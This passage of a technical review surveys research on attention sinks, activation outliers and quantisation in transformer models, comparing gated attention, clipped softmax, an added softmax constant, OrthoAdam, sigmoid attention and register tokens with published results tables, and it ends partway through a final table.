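Bondarenko and colleagues also trained gated versions of two larger OPT models, for 100,000 steps each.

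| Model and design | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m baseline | 13.19 | 253 | 2,689 | 37.52 |
| OPT-350m with gate | 13.01 | 65.4 | 261 | 14.42 |
| OPT-1.3B baseline | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 | 989.6 |
| OPT-1.3B with gate | 12.21 | 67.2 | 444 | 29.95 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the gated model's full-precision perplexity was 0.08 worse than the baseline's. That difference could be chance, since the researchers don't report the spread between runs for these models. The W8A8 result is less likely to be chance. Quantisation raised the gated model's perplexity by about 0.5 at 125 million parameters, 1.4 at 350 million and 17.7 at 1.3 billion. The largest value was almost the same in the two bigger models, so it can't explain why the damage grew so much. At 1.3 billion parameters, the quantised gated model was still far better than the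 quantised baseline, which had a perplexity of 989.6, but its perplexity more than doubled after quantisation, so the gate did not solve the problem.

The researchers expected their methods to have the same effect on larger models but acknowledged that they had not tested this. Developers have since added gates to much larger language models, and Su and colleagues group this work under gated attention.

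Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Bondarenko and colleagues also tried adding gates to a pretrained one, Meta's OPT-1.3B, and training it for another 4,000 steps. They doubled the gate's output so that a half-open gate would leave the model unchanged at the start. The largest activation ended at 50.9, compared with 79.3 after the same training without gates, and perplexity was 29.18 instead of 29.46. Kurtosis remained high, at 665. They also added a small penalty on large feed-forward outputs, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement.

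### Why clipped softmax failed on OPT

Clipped softmax raised OPT-125m's full-precision perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. W8A8 perplexity also rose, from 21.18 to 37.20, but clipping can't be blamed for that, because the baseline with weight decay already had a W8A8 perplexity of 39.46, which varied a lot between runs. Milder clipping, with $\alpha=4$ instead of 12, brought full-precision perplexity down to 15.86, slightly better than the baseline with weight decay.

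Kurtosis did rise with every increase in $\alpha$, from 2,080 without clipping to 5,764 at $\alpha=1$ and nearly 20,000 at $\alpha=12$. None of the clipped models performed nearly as well as the gated model in W8A8.

*Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) offers a plausible explanation. In BERT, every token can attend to the whole text, but in OPT a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token has one to choose from and the last has 512. The same $\gamma$ can't suit both. At $\alpha=12$, clipping removes weights below about 0.023, so a head that spreads its attention equally outputs nothing only from the 44th token onwards. The head can never output nothing for the first token, because that token's entire weight goes to itself.

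This might also explain the kurtosis, though Liao and Monz did not test it. If heads output zeros for most of a text but not for its opening tokens, the few nonzero outputs stand out more from the rest, even if the largest of them has shrunk.

They did test a version of clipped softmax that adjusts $\gamma$ to the number of tokens available. OPT-125m then reached a perplexity of 15.86 at full precision, matching the baseline, and 18.33 in W8A8. They took the baseline figures from the 2023 paper instead of training their own. The match at full precision is also weak evidence of how a model without outliers performs, because this model still had them, with a largest value of 241. Their setting for OPT removes only weights below about a tenth of the average, so equal attention is no longer a no-op anywhere in the text. On OPT-350m, the adjusted version did much worse than the ordinary model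 in W8A8.

### A hidden cost on BERT

Liao and Monz also retrained BERT-base from scratch and initially confirmed the 2023 result. Clipped softmax improved perplexity from 4.71 to 4.51 and cut the largest value from 3,857 to 79. But the model with clipped softmax did much worse after fine-tuning on the GLUE language tests, averaging 68.2 compared with 81.7 for the model without it. On a test of judging how similar two sentences are, the score fell from 85.3 to 41.8.

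They attribute this to text length as well. All the training texts had 128 tokens, while the texts in GLUE vary in length. At their setting, equal attention is a no-op only in texts of 41 tokens or more. In a shorter text, a head relying on that no-op would instead add an average of irrelevant tokens. The models' accuracy at filling in missing words fits this account. Clipped softmax was ahead with 128 tokens (69.0% to 68.4%) but behind with 32 tokens (57.0% to 59.4%).

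Text length doesn't seem to fully explain the lower scores, because adjusting $\gamma$ to each text's length raised the GLUE average only to 73.8, about eight points below the ordinary model. Outliers might help a model adapt to new tasks, or clipping might do some other harm. The fine-tuning settings may also have favored the ordinary model, since Liao and Monz based them on those for RoBERTa, which uses ordinary softmax. They didn't include a gated BERT. Fine-tuning one on the same tests would help to separate these possibilities, because a gate has no threshold that depends on length.

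Outliers also varied considerably from run to run in their experiments. On texts of 256 tokens, the two versions of clipped softmax use almost exactly the same $\gamma$. Yet in BERT-small, one version had a largest value of 252 and a W8A8 perplexity of 9.28, while the other had 103 and 6.45.

### Retests on newer models

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, tried both designs on LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4, using three random seeds. Like OPT, these models attend only to earlier tokens, but clipped softmax did not fail on them as it did on OPT. In the LLaMA model, it reduced kurtosis from 91.7 to 3.3 and W8A8 perplexity from 30.19 to 10.26, while full-precision perplexity rose only from 8.98 to 9.05. The gate did better still, with a perplexity of 8.26 at full precision and 9.21 in W8A8.

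However, this is not a clean replication, because Luo and colleagues also changed the residual design. They took finished models and continued training them with a second softmax that sets how much each layer draws on earlier ones. This change created much of the problem that the gate and the clipping then solved. On a standard collection of texts, W8A8 quantization raised the original LLaMA model's perplexity from 11.32 to 11.79, but raised the redesigned model's from 11.08 to 38.24.

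The Qwen results also show that a model with low outlier scores can still compress poorly. Clipping and the gate both reduced kurtosis to 3.03, about that of a bell curve, but W8A8 perplexity was still 21.38 with clipping and 19.26 with the gate, compared with about 10.5 at full precision.

### Is the no-op explanation right?

The two designs could work even if the explanation behind them were wrong or incomplete. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a strong attention sink in a model whose vectors stay much smaller than usual, so a head can concentrate its attention without extreme values in the residual stream. This undermines the claim that a wide spread of scores forces the feed-forward block to produce extreme values, although most ordinary models may still achieve the spread that way.

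*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes more broadly that outliers let heads scale their output up or down according to context. A no-op would be the extreme case. This fits the partial updates in BERT, and it might help explain why the gate did better than clipping on OPT, since a gate can reduce a head's output by any amount without changing how the head divides attention among the tokens.

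Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) reject the no-op explanation altogether in *TWEO*. They fed random noise into Qwen2.5-0.5B and still found values above 1,000, while an untrained copy of the model stayed below 10 on real text. They conclude that extreme values come from the structure of the trained weights, not from the data. In one image model, they traced a value of 880 to a feed-forward layer whose two matrices had become strongly aligned with each other and with the input. A simple calculation from that alignment predicted 884.

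Their calculation convincingly explains how the layer produces the value, but not why training aligned the matrices, which is the question the no-op explanation addresses. A mechanism learned from text could also respond to random noise, so finding outliers with random noise doesn't rule out that they first developed to support no-ops.

A more serious limitation is that the explanation covers only some outliers. It predicts attention sinks and massive activations, which are large values on the few tokens that serve as sinks. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) accept the explanation for attention to the first token. But when they changed softmax so that heads could output nothing, the sinks largely disappeared while large values remained in fixed coordinates across all tokens. They attribute these outlier features mainly to Adam, which Elhage and colleagues had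 also suspected. Remaining outlier features might be why the gated OPT-1.3B still lost so much performance in W8A8, but Bondarenko and colleagues did not measure the different kinds of outlier separately.

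## Does adding a constant to the softmax stop outliers?

Adding a constant to the softmax denominator also lets an attention head output almost nothing. Miller (2023) proposed this in a blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*, as a simpler fix than clipping or gates. The post included no experiments, though Miller was 99.44% sure that the change would solve the outlier problem. Later tests suggest that it removes many attention sinks and the massive activations that go with them, but leaves outlier features about as large as before.

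### The extra term

Miller's version of softmax adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(s)_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{1+\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Suppose a head gives each of three tokens a score of −3. Ordinary softmax gives each token a weight of one third, because it depends only on the differences between scores. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each weight is about 0.043, and the three add up to 0.13. As the scores fall further, the total approaches zero. When a head finds a good match, the extra 1 changes the weights only a little. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.87, 0.043 and 0.043, compared with 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 under ordinary softmax. The ratios between the weights stay the same, and every weight passes some gradient back, which clipped weights don't.

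Because exp(0) is 1, the formula is equivalent to attending to an extra token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is all zeros. In the example, this token gets 0.87 of the weight and adds nothing to the average. It absorbs attention as separators do in BERT, so no real token has to become a sink.

But the extra token does not reduce the required gap between scores. For 127 real tokens to get only 1% of the weight together, each of their scores must be about 9.4 below zero, the same gap that an ordinary head needs between its sink and the other tokens. For 4,096 tokens the gap is about 12.9. Bondarenko and colleagues argued that this gap forces feed-forward blocks to produce extreme values, so it isn't obvious why adding 1 should help. One possible reason is that an ordinary head has to make one token very different from the rest, whereas a head with the constant can lower all the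 scores together.

The constant also turns out to be a kind of gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this for a version in which a learned number $b$ sets the size of the constant, $\exp(b)$. The resulting weights equal the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by

$$g = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\log\sum_j \exp(s_j) - b\Big)$$

Miller's formula is the case $b=0$. With three scores of −3, the logarithm is −1.90 and the gate is 0.13, as before. This gate closes only when all the scores are low, whereas the gates that Bondarenko and colleagues used have their own parameters, so they can close even when the scores are high. The simplest of those separate gates added fewer than 10,000 parameters to BERT-base, although Miller objected that separate gates add millions.

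### A model that still needed its opening tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran the first test within months, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They trained two models with 160 million parameters under the same settings, one with the ordinary softmax and one with Miller's. They wanted models that could process endless text while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Ordinary models often fail at this because the sink tokens at the start of the text drop out of memory. The table shows perplexity when part of that memory was reserved for opening tokens.

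| Opening tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Constant added | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

With four opening tokens, the two models performed about equally well. Without any, the model with the constant collapsed and did far worse than the ordinary one. Xiao and colleagues call the constant a slight improvement, but that is true only with four opening tokens. They measured perplexity on a single book and did not report outliers, but a collapse this large suggests that the model still used its opening tokens as sinks.

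### Which change removed which outliers

Kaul and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they tested the constant together with a second change aimed at outlier features and, in their smaller models, tested each change alone. They trained GPT-2 models of four sizes and a small Llama 2 model on web text split into sequences of 256 tokens.

The second change is an optimiser called OrthoAdam. Ordinary Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and makes relatively large updates where the squared gradients have been small. Kaul and colleagues found that, in a GPT-2 trained with Adam, the coordinates with the largest feed-forward output weights also had unusually small squared gradients. OrthoAdam multiplies the gradients by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's rule and rotates the update back, so it does not treat any coordinate of the residual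 stream specially.

In the table, "first token on top" is the share of cases in which the first token gets the most attention, counted over heads and attending tokens. Kurtosis is calculated from the values within a token's vector and averaged over layers. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

| Model and changes | Perplexity | First token on top | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
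|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 130M** | | | | |
| Neither | 22.9 | 52.7% | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Constant | 22.7 | 2.4% | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Both | 22.8 | 1.9% | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| **GPT-2, 350M** | | | | |
| Neither | 16.4 | 57.9% | 820.3 | 161.8 |
| Both | 16.3 | 2.1% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| **GPT-2, 1.4B** | | | | |
| Neither | 13.4 | 64.8% | 1,656.5 | 351.9 |
| Both | 13.3 | 3.3% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
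| **Llama 2, 130M** | | | | |
| Neither | 17.4 | 10.5% | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Constant | 17.2 | 1.6% | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 10.3% | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 17.3 | 1.7% | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the 130M GPT-2, the constant alone almost eliminated attention to the first token. It also cut the largest value in that token's vector from 7,018 to 1,134, close to the largest value in the other tokens' vectors, 967. Those other vectors hardly changed, so the constant removed the sinks and the massive activation but left the outlier features in place. OrthoAdam alone sharply reduced the outlier features, but the first token kept most of its attention and its extreme values. The 60M GPT-2 behaved the same way.

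In Llama 2, OrthoAdam alone had no effect on outlier features, which disappeared only when the model also had the constant. The OrthoAdam run is within about 2% of the ordinary run on every measure, which is surprising for two different optimisers, so the run would be worth repeating. Until someone repeats it, the claim by Kaul and colleagues that sinks and outlier features are unrelated is secure only for GPT-2.

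OrthoAdam also needs each normalisation layer to have one learned scale for the whole vector. In shorter runs of the 130M GPT-2 with both the constant and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 with this change, 188 with standard LayerNorm, and 381 with an RMSNorm that has a separate scale for each coordinate.

Results with other optimisers support the idea that Adam's separate treatment of each parameter causes outlier features. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 71 with RMSProp, which also treats parameters separately, and 3 to 5 with plain gradient descent, which doesn't. But gradient descent is much slower. With momentum (a running average of past gradients), it reached a perplexity of 25.3, better than Adam's 26.6, but took eight times as many steps.

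Removing all the outliers made the models much easier to compress. Kaul and colleagues tested a deliberately crude 8-bit format, with a single scale for each matrix of weights or activations. In a separate test, they stored only the weights in 4 bits.

| Model | Changes | Full precision | Crude 8-bit | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | Neither | 22.89 | 46.49 | 679.9 |
| | Both | 22.78 | 23.21 | 24.0 |
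| GPT-2, 350M | Neither | 16.37 | 52.49 | 118,507 |
| | Both | 16.31 | 16.50 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | Neither | 13.44 | 45.05 | 3,578 |
| | Both | 13.33 | 13.45 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Neither | 17.39 | 43.61 | 21.5 |
| | Both | 17.31 | 20.85 | 19.7 |

The ordinary 1.4B model scored 13.68 with a finer 8-bit recipe, so most of the damage in the crude 8-bit column comes from the recipe rather than from 8-bit storage itself. Models with only one of the changes were not quantised, so these results don't show how much the constant contributes by itself.

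They also fine-tuned the 130M GPT-2 to follow instructions. The version with both changes reached a perplexity of 18.29, against 18.33 for the ordinary one. It showed no sign of the damage that clipped softmax had done to BERT's performance after fine-tuning, but perplexity is a less demanding test than the language tasks on which BERT failed.

### If sinks vanish and outlier features stay

A model with only the constant predicts text slightly better than its baseline, but it still has outlier features. The result therefore shows only that something else can replace sinks and massive activations, not that models can do without outlier features. It neither supports nor contradicts the noise-suppression conjecture, which is about outlier features.

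With the constant added, attention heads could output nothing without a sink, but the kurtosis of ordinary tokens still rose from 141.5 to 144.2 in GPT-2 and from 170.0 to 181.2 in Llama 2. So the need for no-ops can't be the main cause of outlier features in either model.

OrthoAdam tests more directly whether outlier features are useful, because it changes training without adding a component to the finished model. The constant slightly improves perplexity by itself, which partly explains why models with both changes seem to perform as well as models with neither. In the fairer comparison, between models that all have the constant, adding OrthoAdam raised perplexity from 31.6 to 31.8 in the 60M GPT-2, from 22.7 to 22.8 in the 130M GPT-2, from 17.2 to 17.3 in Llama 2, and from 26.6 to 26.8 in the shorter GPT-2 runs.

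These differences are under 1%, and Kaul and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so any one difference could be due to chance. But all four are in the same direction, so outlier features may be slightly useful, or Adam may work a little better without the rotation. In the shorter runs that all used OrthoAdam, perplexity was 26.8 with a kurtosis of 3.0 and 26.7 with a kurtosis of 381. We would expect a much larger gap if outlier features did something important that nothing else could do.

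However, OrthoAdam may spread the large values out instead of removing them. Rotating a vector with one coordinate of 3,200 can turn it into a vector with 1,024 coordinates of 100 each and no outlier. Both vectors have the same length, so RMSNorm would divide them by the same number, and outlier-driven rescaling could continue while kurtosis fell to that of a bell curve.

The published figures are compatible with this. In the 350M GPT-2 with both changes, the largest value in an ordinary token's vector averages 333. If the vector's 1,024 values follow a bell curve, their typical size is nearly 100 and the vector's length is about 3,000. The largest value in the baseline's vectors averages 3,801, so their average length is at least that. The two models' vectors may therefore be about equally long. Measuring whether a single direction dominates the OrthoAdam model's residual stream would show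 whether the model lacks outlier features or only spreads them across many coordinates.

### Why some tests still found sinks

Kaul and colleagues found almost no attention sinks with the constant, while the model Xiao and colleagues trained still depended on its opening tokens. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) found a partial effect in *Softpick*, where the constant cut the share of heads with a sink from 34.9% to 16.4%. They trained models with 340 million parameters for 10,000 steps and counted a head as having a sink if the first token got more than 30% of its attention on average.

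Text length might explain some of the disagreement. A constant of 1 has less effect when there are more tokens to outweigh it, and the models that kept their sinks were trained on longer texts. Xiao and colleagues used 2,048 tokens and Zuhri and colleagues used 4,096, while Kaul and colleagues used 256. Nobody seems to have varied the length while measuring sinks directly.

### A learned constant

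The constant can be learned, so training can adjust it if 1 is too weak for long texts. GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate learned number $b$ for each head and adds $\exp(b)$ to the denominator instead of 1. With $b=5$, three tokens with scores of 0 get a total weight of only 0.02. The head can then output almost nothing without pushing its scores far below zero.

GPT-OSS is the largest-scale use of the idea covered here, but it provides little evidence of how the constant affects quality, because OpenAI released no otherwise identical model with ordinary softmax. GPT-OSS also still has outlier features. Zuhri and colleagues compared the learned constant with other designs, but their runs were too short to test quality meaningfully.

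| Design, 340M parameters | Heads with a sink | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 34.9% | 6,453 |
| Constant of 1 | 16.4% | 574 |
| Learned constant | 8.8% | 1,800 |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 136 |

The learned constant resulted in fewer sinks than the fixed one but higher kurtosis. Zuhri and colleagues compute kurtosis over all tokens' values at once, so it can't be used to tell which kind of outlier remained.

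Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, gave each head a learned key whose value vector is fixed at zero. The key's score depends on the attending token, so the amount added to the softmax denominator can differ between tokens. In a model of about 60 million parameters, attention sinks on the first token and massive activations both disappeared, and validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the baseline.

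They then fixed the value vector at a nonzero value. As they made it larger, attention moved from the extra key back to the first token. With the largest vector pointing along a single coordinate, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key and 25.9% had one on the first token, while the loss stayed at 3.71. This is good evidence for the no-op account of *sinks*, because the extra key attracted attention only while it contributed little to the output.

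### Attention weights that need not sum to one

Sigmoid attention goes further than adding a constant and doesn't divide by a sum at all. It converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently, so a high weight on one token doesn't lower the others. When Gu and colleagues trained a 60M model this way, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, the share rose to 30.2%. Sinks therefore depended on the weights having to sum to one, not on the exponential function in softmax.

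*Softpick* reports a similar contrast. The function that gives the paper its name replaces softmax with

$$\mathrm{softpick}(s)_i = \frac{\max(\exp(s_i)-1,\,0)}{\sum_j |\exp(s_j)-1|}$$

Softpick gives no weight to scores of zero or below, but negative scores still enlarge the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. Zuhri and colleagues also tried leaving negative scores out of the denominator, which makes the positive scores' weights sum to one again. In the short runs, 25.6% of heads still had a sink with this variant, compared with none for softpick, so giving individual tokens exactly zero weight is evidently not enough to prevent sinks.

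*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves the same conclusion for a toy task in which a model must respond to a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. Any softmax model that does the task well must have a sink at the positions without a trigger. This requirement comes from softmax and doesn't apply to transformers in general. An attention function that sets negative scores to zero, without making the weights sum to one, can solve the task with no sink, and a trained one-layer model using it did so with comparable accuracy.

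The drawbacks of these functions appear mainly in larger models. The table includes two of the 1B-model comparisons from *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), which differ in how the model represents word order. One uses ALiBi, which lowers the scores of distant tokens, and the other uses RoPE, which rotates the vectors from which a head computes its scores.

| Function | Size | Measure | Softmax | New function |
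|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 60M | Loss (lower is better) | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | 1B | Loss (lower is better) | 3.07 | 3.10 |
| Sigmoid, ALiBi | 1B | Average score on nine tests | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| Sigmoid, RoPE | 1B | Average score on nine tests | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| Softpick | 340M | Perplexity (lower is better) | 23.85 | 24.32 |
| Softpick | 1.8B | Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.10 | 17.87 |

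A loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07 means about 3% higher perplexity. Softpick's perplexity at 1.8B parameters was 18% higher than softmax's, and it scored 43.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Zuhri and colleagues trained both models with the softmax model's settings, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

They suggest two causes unrelated to outliers. The first is that softpick can weaken a good match in long texts. If one token scores 3 and a hundred others score −3, softmax gives the good match a weight of 0.80, but softpick gives it only 0.17. The second is that many heads stop working. At the end of training, 20.9% of the heads in the 1.8B model output almost exactly zero on at least 95% of tokens, compared with 9.1% in the 340M model. Switching those heads off more than doubled the smaller model's perplexity but raised the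 larger model's only from 20.9 to 21.5, so the larger model had apparently lost the use of them altogether. The share of dead heads was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have revived more of them.

The 1.4B GPT-2 with the added constant and OrthoAdam had almost no sinks, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, and a perplexity of 13.3, compared with the baseline's 13.4. This is evidence against another possible reading of the pattern, that sinks and massive activations become more useful as models grow.

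## Do register tokens remove outliers or move them?

Register tokens mostly move outliers. A register token is an extra learned input that doesn't correspond to any word or part of an image, and the model discards its output. In models trained with registers, massive activations appear on a register instead of on the tokens that carry content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) proposed registers for image models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* after finding that a few patches of plain background had unusually long vectors.

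### What happens to background patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. For example, a 224×224-pixel image cut into 14×14-pixel patches gives 256 tokens. Many of these models also have a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image.

Darcet and colleagues mainly studied DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. They measured each patch's norm (the length of its vector) at the output. In the largest model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, which would be about six patches out of 256. A few extreme coordinates seem to account for these long vectors. Sun and colleagues (2024) found fewer than four massive activations per image in the large versions of DINOv2 and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. These activations were always in the same coordinates, but the patches varied from image to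 image.

In the largest DINOv2, high-norm patches began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them. Size doesn't fully explain them, though, because Darcet and colleagues also found them in smaller versions of two other image models, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated many of the measurements in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and found that the base-size OpenCLIP had at least about as many high-norm patches as the much larger "huge" version.

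Baxevanakis and colleagues also report that some patches in DINOv2-L attract a great deal of attention without having a high norm. This may be because they measured norms at the output of the final layer. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the later layers of DINOv2-L but not in its final output, so the patches may have had high norms before that point.

The affected patches closely resembled their neighbours before the first layer, so they contained little information of their own. Darcet and colleagues tested what the patches' final vectors contained by training simple linear models to extract different kinds of information from a single token.

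| Information read from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Original pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The high-norm patches had lost much of the information about their own part of the image and gained information about the whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model detects redundant patches and uses them to store and process global information. They considered this a problem only because it happens in patches that other tasks need.

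### Training with registers

The solution was to give the model spare tokens, called registers, from the start. Each register begins as a learned vector that is the same for every image. It joins the patches and the class token before the first layer, then passes through every attention and feed-forward block like any other token. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%.

Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without four registers. They kept each model fixed and tested its features on classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel), depth estimation and finding objects without labels. The last test used LOST, an existing method that looks for a group of patches that stands out from the rest of the image.

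| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Objects found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III + registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP + registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 + registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |

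Classification results hardly changed. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. The improvements in object discovery for DeiT-III and DINOv2 are far too large to be chance, and they appeared on all three datasets tested. OpenCLIP did slightly worse on all three. Its high-norm patches were visible in the keys and queries but not in the value vectors, which LOST used for this model, so there was little for registers to fix.

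In DINOv2 with four registers, the high norms moved from the patches to the registers, and no other token had an unusually high norm. The registers also took over the global information from the patches. In a separate comparison on the aircraft test, a single register scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% scored by the high-norm patches in a model without registers.

A model with registers therefore still has outliers, so its scores can't show that massive activations are useless. They do show that massive activations don't have to sit on tokens with content. The better scores on segmentation and object discovery suggest that the original location was harmful. Ordinary patches contained about as much local information with registers as without (65.8% against 66.3% on the position test), so the improvement probably comes from the few patches that no longer lose their content.

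Darcet and colleagues also trained DINOv2 with 1, 2, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps and gave most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers.

Newer designs such as *ViT-5* (2026), an updated recipe for vision transformers, include registers. *ViT-5* gives them their own position encoding, because without one a register would match patches in some parts of the image better than others.

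### A store of information or a constant?

Sun and colleagues interpreted registers differently. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, they found massive activations on only one of the four registers, register 3, which also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer. They suggested that such a register gives attention heads a fixed vector to add to their output, like the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, without needing to store anything about the image.

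To test this, they replaced every register's vector, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers contained no information about the image being processed. ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less in all four model sizes and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The same replacement made no difference in MAE (Masked Autoencoder) models, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of images and have a dummy token that works like a register.

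The linear tests by Darcet and colleagues show that a register contains global information, while the averaging test shows that the model doesn't need that information to classify ImageNet photos. Both can be true, and normalisation is one possible explanation. Suppose a register has 1,024 coordinates, one fixed at 300 and the rest about 1 in size and different for each image. After RMSNorm, the large coordinate is about 32 and the others are about 0.11. An attention head uses the same matrices for every token, so it can't amplify the register's small values without amplifying the same coordinates in other tokens. The register's key and value are therefore nearly the same for every image. A linear model trained only on registers can scale the small values back up.

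In this account, the massive activation keeps the register constant across images. Without it, the register would pick up image-specific content, because it attends to the image in every layer.

The averaging test covered only classification, so registers might still supply image information that helps with segmentation or depth. It is also not obvious why ImageNet accuracy improves with up to 16 registers if each one only supplies a constant, although different heads could use different constants. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) examines both kinds of token in DINOv2 more closely, using sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into simpler features.

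### Sink tokens and learned keys in language models

The counterpart of a register in a language model is a sink token, a learned token placed at the start of every training text. Xiao and colleagues proposed it because ordinary models seem to use several opening tokens as sinks. They suggested that this happens because the training texts have no consistent first token. The content of the opening tokens hardly matters. When Llama-2-13B processed a long book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens in place of four recent ones lowered it to 5.40, and replacing those first four with line breaks still gave 5.60.

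Two 160-million-parameter models, one trained with a sink token and one without, had similar loss curves over 143,000 steps and similar scores on seven language tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model with a sink token scored 45.6% and the ordinary one 45.2%. The sink token also replaced several opening tokens. With only that token and recent text in memory, the model trained with it had a perplexity of 18.01, about the level that the ordinary model reached only with two opening tokens. Without the sink token, its perplexity rose to 1,235, so it relied heavily on the token.

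Sun and colleagues compared their GPT-2 with extra keys and values not only with an ordinary GPT-2 but also with one that had a sink token. With an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, each attention head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of the real tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. The vectors $k'$ and $v'$ are learned parameters. Every token can attend to this extra key-value pair, which adds a multiple of the fixed vector $v'$ to the head's output. In the smallest GPT-2, the extra vectors would add about 18,000 parameters.

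All three models reached the same validation score after 50,000 steps. Sun and colleagues report it as a perplexity of 3.04, but that number is almost certainly the loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21. The model with a sink token still had massive activations, but the model with extra keys and values had none and put most of its attention on those extra entries, even in the first layer.

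The difference probably comes from how each design produces a key. A sink token has a vector in the residual stream, and each head computes the token's key and value from that vector with the same matrices it uses for words. To stand out in every later layer, the token needs a vector very different from the others, which a massive activation provides. The extra keys and values don't depend on the residual stream, so no vector needs to grow. The survey by Su and colleagues makes a similar distinction, listing learned prefix tokens among the ways to use attention sinks and learned attention biases among the ways to reduce them.

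Three simpler designs failed to remove massive activations from GPT-2. The first added Miller's constant of 1 to the softmax denominator, the second added a learned vector to each head's output without changing the attention weights, and the third added a learned coordinate to the queries and keys. The first design's failure is surprising because Kaul and colleagues found that the same change greatly reduced the first token's extreme values in their own GPT-2.

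The learned key may matter more than the learned value, since massive activations also disappeared from Gu and colleagues' model, where the extra value was fixed at zero. But the two groups trained different models, so testing all the combinations in one model would be more convincing.

Unlike a sink token, then, the extra keys and values are a full substitute for massive activations, at least in a small language model.

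### Adding a register to a finished model

A model can use a register even if it was trained without one. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP to a small set of feed-forward neurons. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were consistently very active on those patches, and similar neurons in earlier layers were active there too. In DINOv2-L, the key layer was 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

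Jiang and colleagues then added one extra token, initially all zeros, to the finished model. For each chosen neuron, they copied its highest activation onto the new token and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the extra token, and the patches no longer had outliers. The same procedure with randomly chosen neurons didn't work. The team compared the modified DINOv2-L with Meta's two published versions, one with trained registers and one without.

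| DINOv2-L | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation | Depth error | Objects found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
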